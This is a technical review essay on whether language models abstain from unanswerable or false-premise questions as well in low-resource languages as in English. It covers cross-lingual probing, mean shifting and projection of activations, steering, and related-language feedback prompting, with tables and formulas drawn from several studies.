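Instruction tuning comes closest to testing whether a model trained to abstain in English will also abstain in Telugu. The multilingual paper refers readers to an earlier paper, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), for the details of the method. Feng, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on English questions, judging each question by a single answer and relabelling wrong answers as abstentions. The fine-tuned model had an abstain accuracy of 0.751 on the English version of HellaSwag, the best of any method they tried with GPT-3.5.

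The multilingual paper doesn't say whether the training questions were in English or in the language of the test, or how the researchers applied the method to GPT-4. This makes GPT-4's fall from 0.656 to 0.330 hard to interpret. If the training was in English, the fall suggests that a trained habit of abstaining transfers badly to low-resource languages. If each language had its own training set, it suggests that the method itself works badly in those languages, perhaps because 200 examples are too few. The paper also gives no scores from before the training, so even if the training was in English, readers can't tell how much it changed the model's behaviour in Telugu.

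There is some reason to expect abstention to work less well in other languages. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* also tested abstention within English using training data from a different dataset or a different model, and abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%. A change of language would add to any loss from a change of subject.

We know of no published experiment that tests a model in other languages before and after English-only abstention training, though one may exist. This holds for IDK fine-tuning, honesty tuning (training a model to be open about what it doesn't know) and reinforcement learning. Developers who train a model this way should treat its behaviour in other languages as unknown until they measure it.

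### Whether the model declines the same questions

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the model abstained on the same questions in different languages. They ran the questions in groups of three languages, using their own feedback method to decide when to abstain. Of the questions on which the model abstained in at least one language, they counted how many it declined in two or all three.

| Group of three languages | Declined in at least two |
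|---|---|
| Related | 74.5% |
| Unrelated | 48.1% |
| High-resource | 70.5% |
| Low-resource | 48.4% |

They conclude that decisions transfer only somewhat, and mainly between closely related languages with plenty of training text. Even this may overstate the transfer, because the overlap also depends on how often the model abstains. If its decisions in the three languages were independent, the overlap would be about 49% if it abstained on 43% of questions in each language, and about 75% if it abstained on 65%. Greater caution in the related languages could therefore explain the whole difference.

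A count in the paper's appendix is harder to inflate in this way. It gives the share of questions on which the model either abstained in all three languages or answered in all three. This share was 23.1% for related languages and 20.9% for unrelated ones, so most of the advantage of related languages disappears. It was 32.1% for high-resource languages and 16.2% for low-resource ones. Three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time, and only the high-resource group did better than that, so the evidence that decisions transferred between languages in the other groups is weak.

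A better measure would compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the abstention rate in each language, as kappa does for judges.

### Why copying the English decision can be wrong

If a model judges its own knowledge badly in Malayalam, one possible fix is to let it decide in English whether to abstain, then apply that decision to the Malayalam question. With GPT-4, this "English decision" method in the table above scored 0.621 on MMLU and 0.576 on HellaSwag in low-resource languages, the best or equal best of the existing methods on both. With Aya-13B, it scored much lower on MMLU, at 0.390.

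These tests probably make copying look better than it would be in practice. Users ask many questions that a model could answer in Malayalam but not in English, but both tests were written in English and so contain few of them.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied how much a model's factual knowledge in two languages overlaps. They started with a small model trained on English text and code, then continued its training on about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Persian, with some English mixed in so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model had to rank the right answer above four plausible wrong ones. The wrong answers for an Iranian's birthplace, for example, were other large Iranian cities, so recognizing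 the person's name as Persian was little help.

The published scores imply the following split for the model trained on the full Persian text:

| | Right in Persian | Wrong in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 31.4% | 21.2% |
| Wrong in English | 15.2% | 32.2% |

Oji and colleagues did not study abstention, but the table shows what would happen if this model abstained perfectly in English and made the same decisions in Persian. It would answer the 52.6% of questions that it gets right in English, and 40% of those answers would be wrong in Persian. It would also decline 15.2% of all the questions despite being able to answer them correctly in Persian. Its correct abstention rate in Persian would be 60% and its false abstention rate 33%, compared with 100% and 0% in English.

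Some of the right answers were lucky guesses. Guessing among five options gets 20% right, and even the original model, which had never been trained on Persian, scored 26%. The 15.2% in particular overstates how many facts the model knew only in Persian. But the 21.2% is a real problem for copying the English decision, because in those cases it leads the model to give a wrong answer.

The researchers also tested how many facts the model had carried over from English rather than learned again from Persian text. They repeated the training after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact. Of the facts the model got right in English, it now got 39.9% right in Persian, down from 59.7%. Removing a similar amount of text at random left the figure at 61.6%, so the drop was not due to having less data. For facts the model got wrong in English, the figure after the targeted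 removal was 24.4%, about as low as for the model with no Persian. Knowing a fact in English therefore raised accuracy in Persian by only about 15 percentage points.

Transfer was weakest for facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. Of the facts it knew in English, the model got 41.5% of the general ones right in Persian after the removal, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The median Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 times for the median general subject, though the two kinds were about equally common in the Persian text. A decision to answer or abstain based on English is least reliable for local people and places, which speakers of the language may be most likely to ask about.

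The model had only 572 million parameters, and Persian shares neither a script nor much vocabulary with English, so transfer to Spanish may be better. Oji and colleagues cite earlier work on large models, which found that increasing model size improves recall of facts overall but does little to improve transfer between languages. That work did not control the training data, so it is weaker evidence about cause.

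### Questions about a supplied passage

Questions about a supplied text give a cleaner test of abstention, because the right response doesn't depend on which facts the model knows in each language. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023) introduced NoMIRACL, a dataset of such questions for testing retrieval systems. These systems search a collection of documents and give the results to a model along with the question. Human annotators judged whether the retrieved passages were relevant.

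The dataset suits products that work this way, because a search in a low-resource language will often find nothing useful. It also lets the tester set the base rate by choosing how many questions come with a relevant passage. A model can still fail such a test because it reads Telugu poorly, so the tester needs answerable questions as controls.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4 and Aya-13B are old models. The published figures only partly show whether current models still have this problem, because they mostly measure wrong answers rather than abstention.

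The language gap in wrong answers also appears in open models. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The models made up information more often in the lower-resource languages, particularly Icelandic. Larger models generally did better, and the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, did worst, with at least one made-up detail in up to 60% of its answers. The researchers counted these errors with classifiers they trained on artificial examples in each language, so a classifier that worked less well in Icelandic could distort the comparison.

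The best evidence about a frontier model comes from ECLeKTic, a Google test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the researchers collected them. Anthropic used it to measure multilingual hallucination in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card, the model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, across 12 languages. If the rest of its answers were right, it correctly answered about 33% of all the questions and 73% of those it chose to answer.

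This differs greatly from Aya-13B, which gave nearly every answer in Telugu or Kannada the same confidence. A model that says it is unsure about more than half of a deliberately hard set of questions can clearly abstain outside English. But the summary gives no English figure for the same questions and only one figure for all 12 languages, so the rate might be 50% in one language and 65% in another. The model might also have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, and the two percentages don't give a rate of false abstention.

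Anthropic also began reporting the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a welcome addition, but two models with the same accuracy gap could differ in whether they abstain or make up an answer when they can't answer a question. To show whether the abstention gap has narrowed, a developer would need to publish both abstention rates for the same questions in each language.

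## Whether the model fails to detect the problem or fails to say so

A model that answers a Telugu question with a false premise may have failed to detect the premise, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Li and Gu, and Liu and colleagues, used probes to show that the second failure is common in English.

A developer can use probes to tell the two failures apart in other languages. The developer trains one probe on the model's activations for answerable and unanswerable questions in English and tests it on Telugu questions, then trains a second probe on Telugu questions and compares both with what the model writes. If the English probe still works in Telugu but the model answers every question, the model probably detects the problem and doesn't say so. If only the Telugu probe works, the signal exists in a different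 form and may not trigger the habit of abstaining that the model learned in English. If neither works, the model probably hasn't detected the problem.

### Probes in eight languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. They built three datasets:

- **FreshQAParallel** has 1,200 questions in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Annotators gave each question a twin with the opposite kind of premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" and "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" GPT-4o translated the questions and linguists checked them.
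- **SeaRefuse** has 6,000 test questions about real and invented people, places, events and works in five of those languages. Most of them are not translations of each other.
- **TrueFalseMultiLang** has 6,085 true and false statements in each of eight languages, including Spanish, German and Thai.

The paper calls its subject "knowledge boundaries", but all three datasets concern things that are false or don't exist, so they are better evidence about questions that have no answer than about questions whose answer the model doesn't know.

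For every layer and language, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They tested each classifier in the other languages. Transfer between languages peaked in the middle layers of Llama and the upper-middle layers of Qwen, then fell towards the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. A plausible reason is that early layers handle the words of a particular language, middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and the last layers prepare a reply in the language of the question.

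*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for problem difficulty. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes did best at about layer 30 when the training and test languages were the same, and at about layer 16 when they differed. A developer who picks the layer with the best English score may therefore pick one that is too late to transfer well to other languages.

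An English probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer, the hardest language to transfer to, even at the layer where transfer worked best. Since guessing gets 50%, the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Khmer probes lost much less accuracy when the researchers applied them to other languages.

### Moving Khmer activations to where the English probe expects them

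The Khmer signal may be intact but in a slightly different place. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to correct for this without changing the model.

Mean shifting assumes that the activation vectors for the same question in the two languages differ by a constant. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the vector for question i in Khmer and y<sub>i</sub> the vector for the same question in English. The best constant δ minimises the sum of ‖y<sub>i</sub> − (x<sub>i</sub> + δ)‖² over all questions. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = mean(y) − mean(x). The developer adds δ to every new Khmer vector and then applies the English probe.

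An imaginary model has only two activations per question. Its English probe classifies a question as unanswerable if the first activation is above 2.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Khmer, case A | (4, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Khmer, case B | (5, 4) | (5, 6) |

In case A, the probe flags both Khmer questions. The English mean is (2, 1) and the Khmer mean is (5, 5), so δ is (−3, −4). Adding δ moves the Khmer questions to (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the probe gets both right. In case B, the means are the same, but adding δ moves the Khmer questions to (2, 0) and (2, 2). The first number is now 2 for both questions, so the probe can't distinguish them.

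Linear projection can handle case B because it can also rotate and stretch the space. It finds the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖², where the rows of X and Y are the Khmer and English vectors. Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXW = XᵀY, so W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY if the inverse exists. In case B, this W maps any point (a, b) to (b − 0.6a, 0.2a). The two Khmer questions map exactly to their English counterparts, and a new Khmer question at (5, 5.5) maps to (2.5, 1), where the probe flags it.

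A real model has thousands of activations per token, but Xiao and colleagues had only about 480 pairs of twin questions for training. With so few pairs, XᵀX has no inverse and many matrices fit equally well, so they used the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest of these matrices.

In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised average accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% at layer 4, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18. Most of the gain was therefore in layers that are poor choices for a probe. A harder language such as Khmer may gain more. Across all eight languages, mean shifting closed much of the gap between transferred probes and probes trained in the test language, and linear projection closed nearly all of it.

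A linear probe computes w·x + b from the activations x and flags the question if the result is above zero. Mean shifting adds a vector δ to x, so the probe computes w·x + (b + w·δ), which is the same score with a different cut-off. If mean shifting repairs a probe, the probe was already ranking the Khmer questions well. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found something similar across English datasets in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. One direction in the activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions in each dataset, but the best cut-off varied.

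Projection also changes w, so it in effect builds a new Khmer probe from translation pairs. In this experiment, the pairs were questions that already had labels, so the researchers could have trained a Khmer probe on them directly. Projection is more useful to a developer who has plenty of translated text but no answerability labels for it. Mean shifting doesn't require translations, since means from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language worked just as well at layer 18.

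### Why Khmer probes did better on other languages

After projection, probes trained on Khmer were more accurate on the other languages than on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projecting English onto the Khmer space removes irrelevant detail. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the English vectors fell from 116 to 87.

A simpler explanation may also be true. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the test questions, so any reasonable probe will score higher in English if the model separates true from false premises more clearly in English than in Khmer.

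With Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer (88.2%) came from a Malay probe and the best for Lao (86.6%) from a Thai probe, both after projection. These are the highest scores among many combinations of layer and language, so they are probably partly due to luck. They still show that the model's activations contain a good deal of information about false premises in both languages.

### Probes that fail to transfer

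Results are worse for unknown questions. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about capital cities, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu.

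The table shows how well one type of classifier detected wrong answers to these questions. The scores are AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks wrong answers above right ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Tested in | Trained in the same language | Trained in English | Trained in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
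| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The signal was present in Urdu, but a classifier trained in English could barely detect it. Datta and colleagues explain how this can happen with a one-dimensional example. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right answers around 5, while in Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right answers around −10. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but the English rule misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer. Mean shifting wouldn't help, because with equal numbers of right and wrong answers the mean is zero in both languages.

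Datta and colleagues probed the final layer, where Xiao and colleagues found that transfer declines. A probe on a middle layer might have given better results.

Transfer also depends on the model. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors for made-up answers in English and tested them in Arabic. For Phi-4-mini, the English detector scored 0.78, as good as one trained in Arabic. For SILMA, a model specialised for Arabic, the English detector scored 0.43, compared with 0.79 for the Arabic one. The researchers had rescaled the measurements in each language separately, so a different average or scale can't explain that failure. A model can therefore be good at Arabic and still represent its errors quite differently in Arabic and English.

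### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also tried to strengthen the signal by fine-tuning models to translate questions, for example from Khmer to English. The training data contained no answers and no labels marking which questions were answerable. Afterwards, probes in the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 88% accuracy, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

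On SeaRefuse, where the probes already scored above 93%, Khmer–English training helped mainly in Chinese:

| | English | Indonesian | Thai | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 97.3% | 95.8% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| After | 97.7% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 95.9% |

The researchers suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate a "self-defense" mechanism in the model's strongest language. This is speculative, and testing it would require a comparison with translations of ordinary text. A bigger limitation for developers is that these gains are in what a probe can read, which doesn't show that the model abstains more often.

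Developers can also train the middle layers to represent a sentence and its translations similarly. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, alternated training on a task with steps that pulled each sentence's middle-layer vector towards that of its translation and away from those of other sentences. The task was to label the parts of a spoken command, such as the time for an alarm. Llama 3's score rose from 51.7 to 55.5 out of 100 on five languages with no task training, including Welsh and Swahili. Some of these languages had only a few hundred sentence pairs of alignment data.

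Liu and Niehues found that ordinary fine-tuning left the similarity between languages almost unchanged, even when the task data covered several languages. They didn't test fine-tuning for abstention, but it may well have the same result.

### What happens when the model gets a hint

A quick way to look for silent detection is to tell the model that the question may have a false premise. If the model had already detected the problem, permission to mention it should make a large difference. Xiao and colleagues tried this on the false-premise questions from the original FreshQA set. The figures are the percentages of questions that the models handled correctly:

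| | Qwen2.5-7B, no hint | Qwen2.5-7B, hint | Qwen2.5-72B, no hint | Qwen2.5-72B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.61 | 41.50 | 58.50 | 72.11 |
| Chinese | 36.05 | 45.58 | 60.54 | 70.75 |
| Vietnamese | 19.73 | 44.22 | 61.90 | 68.03 |
| Thai | 19.73 | 32.65 | 55.10 | 67.35 |
| Indonesian | 22.45 | 38.10 | 59.18 | 72.79 |
| Malay | 19.05 | 37.41 | 55.78 | 73.47 |
| Khmer | 8.16 | 11.56 | 33.33 | 44.90 |
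| Lao | 0.68 | 2.04 | 31.29 | 38.10 |

All the percentages fit a set of 147 questions. With the hint, the 7B model went from 29 correct responses to 65 in Vietnamese, but only from one to three in Lao. In many of the Vietnamese failures, the model probably detected the problem but didn't say so. That explains almost none of the Lao failures, unless the model detected the problem and the hint still didn't get it to say so.

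The Lao result doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the false premises. The model may have struggled to understand the Lao hint or to write an acceptable reply in Lao. A developer can check by keeping the questions in Lao but giving the hint and allowing replies in English. If the model then identifies the false premises, the difficulty was in reading the hint or writing the reply.

Every question in the Vietnamese experiment had a false premise, so the experiment also needs a control set of answerable questions. Testing the model on the matching true-premise questions in FreshQAParallel would show how many answerable questions it now declines.

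### Mathematics in English, French and Greek

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) compared internal signals with replies more directly. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 5 translated the problems into French and Greek. Human reviewers checked 100 problems per language and found 97% of the French and 95% of the Greek translations accurate.

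The study covers Gemma-4-31B, two sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Llama-based models that other developers had adapted to French (French-Alpaca) and Greek (Krikri). Most models solved more problems in English than in Greek. Gemma's accuracy was 61.3% in English and 56.5% in Greek, and Llama's was 23.3% and 14.4%.

Probes for solvability also did best in English. Their AUROC was 0.028 to 0.038 higher in English than in Greek for Gemma and the Qwen models, and 0.079 higher for Krikri, even though its developers had adapted it to Greek. English's advantage over French was statistically significant for only two models.

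A single probe trained on all the available languages did as well as or slightly better than separate probes in every comparison. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that the models largely share one solvability signal across languages. This conclusion calls for caution because Datta and colleagues found that training on pooled languages worked well in Urdu, where training on English alone failed. The mathematics study shows that one probe can serve three languages, but not that a probe trained only on English would work in Greek.

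The researchers then measured how often each model's reply matched the probe's verdict. Under the standard prompt, they simply asked for a step-by-step solution. An "aware" prompt also asked the model to check whether the problem was solvable and to say if it wasn't. The rates of agreement on unsolvable problems, first with the standard prompt and then with the aware one, were:

| Model | English | French | Greek |
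|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.1% → 76.2% | 25.3% → 79.1% | 28.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% → 77.3% | 53.2% → 81.5% | 53.5% → 83.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9% → 79.6% | 52.4% → 81.9% | 50.6% → 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% → 51.0% | 37.4% → 51.4% | 30.5% → 52.3% |
| French-Alpaca | 33.0% → 43.4% | 30.8% → 55.8% | – |
| Krikri | 37.5% → 41.3% | – | 27.3% → 55.6% |

For the multilingual models, changing the prompt made a much larger difference than changing the language. With Gemma, the new prompt roughly tripled agreement in all three languages. If a multilingual model like Gemma rarely abstains in Greek, the developer should try a better prompt first.

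Across both prompts and all the problems, the three multilingual models matched the probe less often in English than in French or Greek. The paper's title refers to this result, but the differences are small. Gemma matched the probe 61.2% of the time in English and 62.6% in Greek. Of the three, only Qwen3-4B showed a statistically significant difference (69.1% in English and 72.8% in the other two languages). Llama matched the probe significantly more often in English.

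Agreement with the probe is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because the model and the probe can both be wrong. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-4B matched the probe on 48.4% of unsolvable English problems but declined only about 25% of them. So on at least about 23% of the problems, both treated an unsolvable problem as solvable. A weaker probe in Greek would produce more such matches and make the model look more faithful there. This can't explain Qwen3-4B's higher French and Greek figures under the aware prompt, where the model abstained much more often, so that result is stronger.

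### Adapting a model to a language

With the aware prompt, the original Llama abstained more successfully in English than in French or Greek. The adapted models abstained most in the language they were adapted to, which was French for French-Alpaca and Greek for Krikri.

For both models, however, false abstentions also rose sharply in the language where correct abstentions rose. Adaptation seems to have made the models more likely to call any problem unsolvable, but not much better at identifying the ones that were. The large increases for French-Alpaca and Krikri in the table above may have the same explanation, because the table covers only unsolvable problems and so can't show false abstentions. Gemma and Qwen had a milder version of this fault. They declined unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages but wrongly declined more solvable ones in French and Greek.

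Some of the false abstentions may have spared the user a wrong answer. French-Alpaca solved fewer than 8% of the solvable problems in either language, so it would have failed on most of those it declined. But telling the user that a solvable problem has no solution is still an error. Developers should retest both abstention rates after adapting a model, and record whether its output is "this cannot be solved" or "I cannot solve this".

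### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The diagnosis assumes that the model can act on any signal a probe can find. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The probe may be detecting something other than answerability. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier using only word counts scored 0.94 on two popular sets of unanswerable questions. The creators had collected the answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so the wording revealed the label. SeaRefuse may have a similar weakness, since its answerable questions came from existing datasets while GPT-4o wrote many of the unanswerable ones. A word counter trained in English would fail in Thai, but a model could represent a question's style similarly in both languages, so a probe that detects style could still work in both. The twin questions in FreshQAParallel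 are a better test.

A probe may also detect only one kind of unanswerable question. In the same study, probes trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another such set, but probes trained on questions that nobody can answer scored close to chance on one of the mathematics sets. A developer who wants a probe to detect false premises should therefore train it on questions that contain them.

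It also matters when the activations are read. Xiao and colleagues read them before the model began its reply. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues sampled 20 tokens from the reply, by which time the model may have written that something is missing, so their probe may partly be detecting what the model had already written.

Finally, a genuine signal may not affect the reply. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested this on the English versions of the same problems. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. When they added a prompt that allowed for unsolvable problems, the second probe's prediction changed much more often than the first's. With Gemma-4-31B, only the second prediction changed on 34.6% of the unsolvable problems, and only the first changed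 on 6.6%. This supports the idea that prompts mainly change what the model says.

The researchers then used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the two probes' directions made the model abstain more on unsolvable problems. At high strengths, it also raised abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to between 60% and 80%, until the researchers restricted steering to tokens where the first probe detected a problem. In Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the probes' readings as intended but had no measurable effect on abstention at any strength, so the signal the probes read apparently did not affect whether these models abstained.

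That failure doesn't prove that Gemma and Llama ignore solvability, because the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the best directions for reading and changing them differed in 59 of 60 cases. Lavi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their direction for its effect on abstention. Adding it made earlier Llama and Gemma models abstain about 96% of the time, and removing it made them answer even when the passage didn't contain the answer. But adding it also made them decline almost every question they could have answered, so a direction that controls abstention may have little to do with detecting when abstention is needed.

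A careful developer would therefore make three checks before concluding that a model detects a problem but doesn't report it. The probe should do much better than a word-count classifier on the same questions. It should also work on activations recorded before the model replies. Finally, a hint or steering should raise correct abstentions in the target language much more than false ones.

### Choosing a remedy

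| Result in the target language | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The English probe works, and a hint helps | The model detects the problem but doesn't say so | A prompt that invites abstention, then abstention training in the target language |
| The English probe works only with a new cut-off | The signal has shifted | A separate cut-off for each language if the probe is part of the product |
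| Only a probe trained in the target language works | The signal takes a different form | Abstention examples in the target language, or training that aligns the middle layers |
| No probe works, and a hint doesn't help | The model doesn't detect the problem | Translation into a language the model reads better, or more training in the target language |
| A probe works, but a hint helps only when the reply is in English | The model can't express the abstention | A fixed message in the user's language |

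The evidence is strongest for prompting, which improved correct abstention in both multilingual studies. Aligning the middle layers is a reasonable idea, but there is no direct evidence yet that it improves abstention.

A developer could also add a probe to the product and withhold the answer whenever the probe detects a problem. Kamiński and colleagues built such a system for English. It handled single questions better than the model alone, but a one-line instruction to abstain worked even better. The probe may be more useful for diagnosis than as part of the product.

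When a model lacks the answer to a question, it may also have no internal sign of doubt for a prompt or steering to bring out. Sadeghi and Becker sorted a model's wrong answers to trivia questions by how often the model repeated them when asked again. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors the model rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it gave nearly every time. If a model keeps giving the same wrong birthplace for a Bengali novelist, the developer has to supply the missing fact, for example by having the model search for it.

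## Using feedback in related languages to close the gap

A model that is bad at judging its Telugu answers may judge them better after criticising them in Kannada, Tamil and Nepali. Feng and colleagues proposed this method, called multilingual feedback, in the same study that measured the language gap. It uses a series of prompts and doesn't change the model's weights, so developers can use it with models that are only available through an API, but they have to run it again for every question.

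### The method step by step

1. The model answers the question.
2. The model reviews its answer k times, each time in a different related language. The prompt asks for a paragraph of feedback on whether the answer is correct. By default, k is 3.
3. The model reads the question, the answer and the critiques, then says whether the answer is true or false.
4. If it says "false", the system abstains. Otherwise, the user gets the answer from step 1.

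One of the paper's examples is a Chinese question about what provides most of our information on the structure of the Earth's core, mantle and lower crust. The options were the magnetic field, plumes of molten rock, samples from deep drilling, and seismic waves. The model chose drilling. Its Arabic critique supported that answer, its Slovak critique rambled about nuclear energy and gravity, and its Danish critique recommended studying the magnetic field. The model then judged its answer to be false and abstained. Abstaining was correct because the right answer is seismic waves.

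The model abstained because it failed to support its answer consistently. Switching languages didn't help it find the missing fact, since none of the critiques mentioned seismic waves.

### Which languages to write the critiques in

Feng and colleagues compared critiques in the question's own language, in English, in random languages and in related ones. The table shows average abstain accuracy in the seven low-resource languages:

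| Language of the critiques | Aya-13B, MMLU | Aya-13B, HellaSwag | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.551 | 0.501 | 0.613 | 0.478 |
| English | 0.599 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.421 |
| Random | 0.583 | 0.551 | 0.631 | 0.457 |
| Related | 0.635 | 0.577 | 0.678 | 0.592 |

Feedback in related languages did best in every column. Each setting used three critiques, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Chance variation in the critiques probably doesn't explain it either, since three runs with related languages had a standard deviation of only 0.009 in low-resource languages.

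The reported gain of "up to 9.2%" is relative. It matches GPT-4's rise on MMLU from 0.621 with the best existing method to 0.678, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. On HellaSwag, the gain over the best existing method was 1.6 points. In high-resource languages, GPT-4 did about as well on MMLU with critiques in English (0.789) as with critiques in related languages (0.785), so there is little reason to use related-language critiques for German or French.

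Aya-13B's 0.635 is still below the 0.664 it would have scored by always abstaining. When it did answer an MMLU question in a low-resource language, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 36% to 40% for the other three settings. It also answered rarely. If R is the share of given answers that are right, effective reliability equals the share of questions answered times (2R − 1). The published averages are −0.0289 for effective reliability and 0.4474 for R, so the share answered is roughly 0.0289 / 0.1052, or 27%. (This is only approximate, because both figures are averages over languages.)

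Feng and colleagues argue that frequent false abstention is desirable in low-resource languages because models are less reliable there. That may be right for questions about drug doses. But for everyday questions, a Telugu speaker gains very little from a model that answers about a quarter of the time and is wrong in more than half of those answers.

### How to compute relatedness

The researchers used Lang2vec, a database that describes languages with vectors of numbers. Each language has six vectors, for properties such as syntax, geography and language family. For languages ℓ and ℓ′, the paper defines distance as the average cosine between matching vectors:

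dist(ℓ, ℓ′) = (1/6) Σ<sub>a</sub> (v<sub>a</sub> · v′<sub>a</sub>) / (‖v<sub>a</sub>‖ ‖v′<sub>a</sub>‖)

It then selects the three languages with the smallest distance. But the printed formula calculates distance as a cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a developer who copies it will select the least related languages. The researchers almost certainly meant one minus the cosine, because their appendix pairs Kannada with the related languages Telugu, Malayalam and Tamil. When they deliberately used the most distant languages instead, ChatGPT's abstain accuracy on MMLU in low-resource languages fell from 0.443 to 0.418.

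Some of the pairings are still odd. Chinese, for example, was paired with Arabic, Slovak and Danish. Ranking languages by family alone paired Chinese, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hungarian each with English, Russian and German. Those are the first three languages in the researchers' list, which suggests that the scores were tied and the software defaulted to list order. Developers should check the selected languages before using them.

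Feng and colleagues also tried other definitions of relatedness with ChatGPT. Choosing languages from the same cultural group in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, worked best:

| How the languages were chosen | Abstain accuracy, low-resource languages |
|---|---|
| By the model itself | 0.436 |
| Syntax | 0.440 |
| All six properties | 0.443 |
| Geography | 0.471 |
| Language family | 0.494 |
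| Sound system | 0.502 |
| Culture | 0.532 |

The researchers conclude that a shared cultural background makes critiques more useful, but grouping languages by culture also changed how well the model knew the critique languages. For Kannada, it replaced three low-resource languages (Telugu, Malayalam and Tamil) with Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, of which only Bengali is low-resource. The second-best grouping, by sound system, paired Tamil with Chinese, Italian and Dutch, which have little cultural connection to it.

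A well-resourced critique language isn't enough either, or the most distant languages would have done better. The best choice may be a language that is fairly close to the question's language and well represented in the training data, such as Hindi for a question in Marathi. The experiments didn't vary closeness and resources separately, so a developer would have to test this guess.

### Fairness between languages

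An average can hide large differences between languages, so Feng and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here, abstain accuracy takes the place of income. With the scores u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>n</sub> sorted from lowest to highest:

G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × Σ (n + 1 − i) u<sub>i</sub> / Σ u<sub>i</sub>]

For two languages that score 0.4 and 0.6, this gives ½ × [3 − 2 × (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) / 1.0] = 0.1. If both languages score the same, G is 0.

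Inequality between languages, measured by the Gini coefficient, was lowest with critiques in related languages (0.028) and highest with English critiques (0.056) among the methods compared. English critiques helped languages with many native speakers more than those with few, so they did nearly as well as related-language critiques when the researchers weighted each language by its number of native speakers (0.604 and 0.615).

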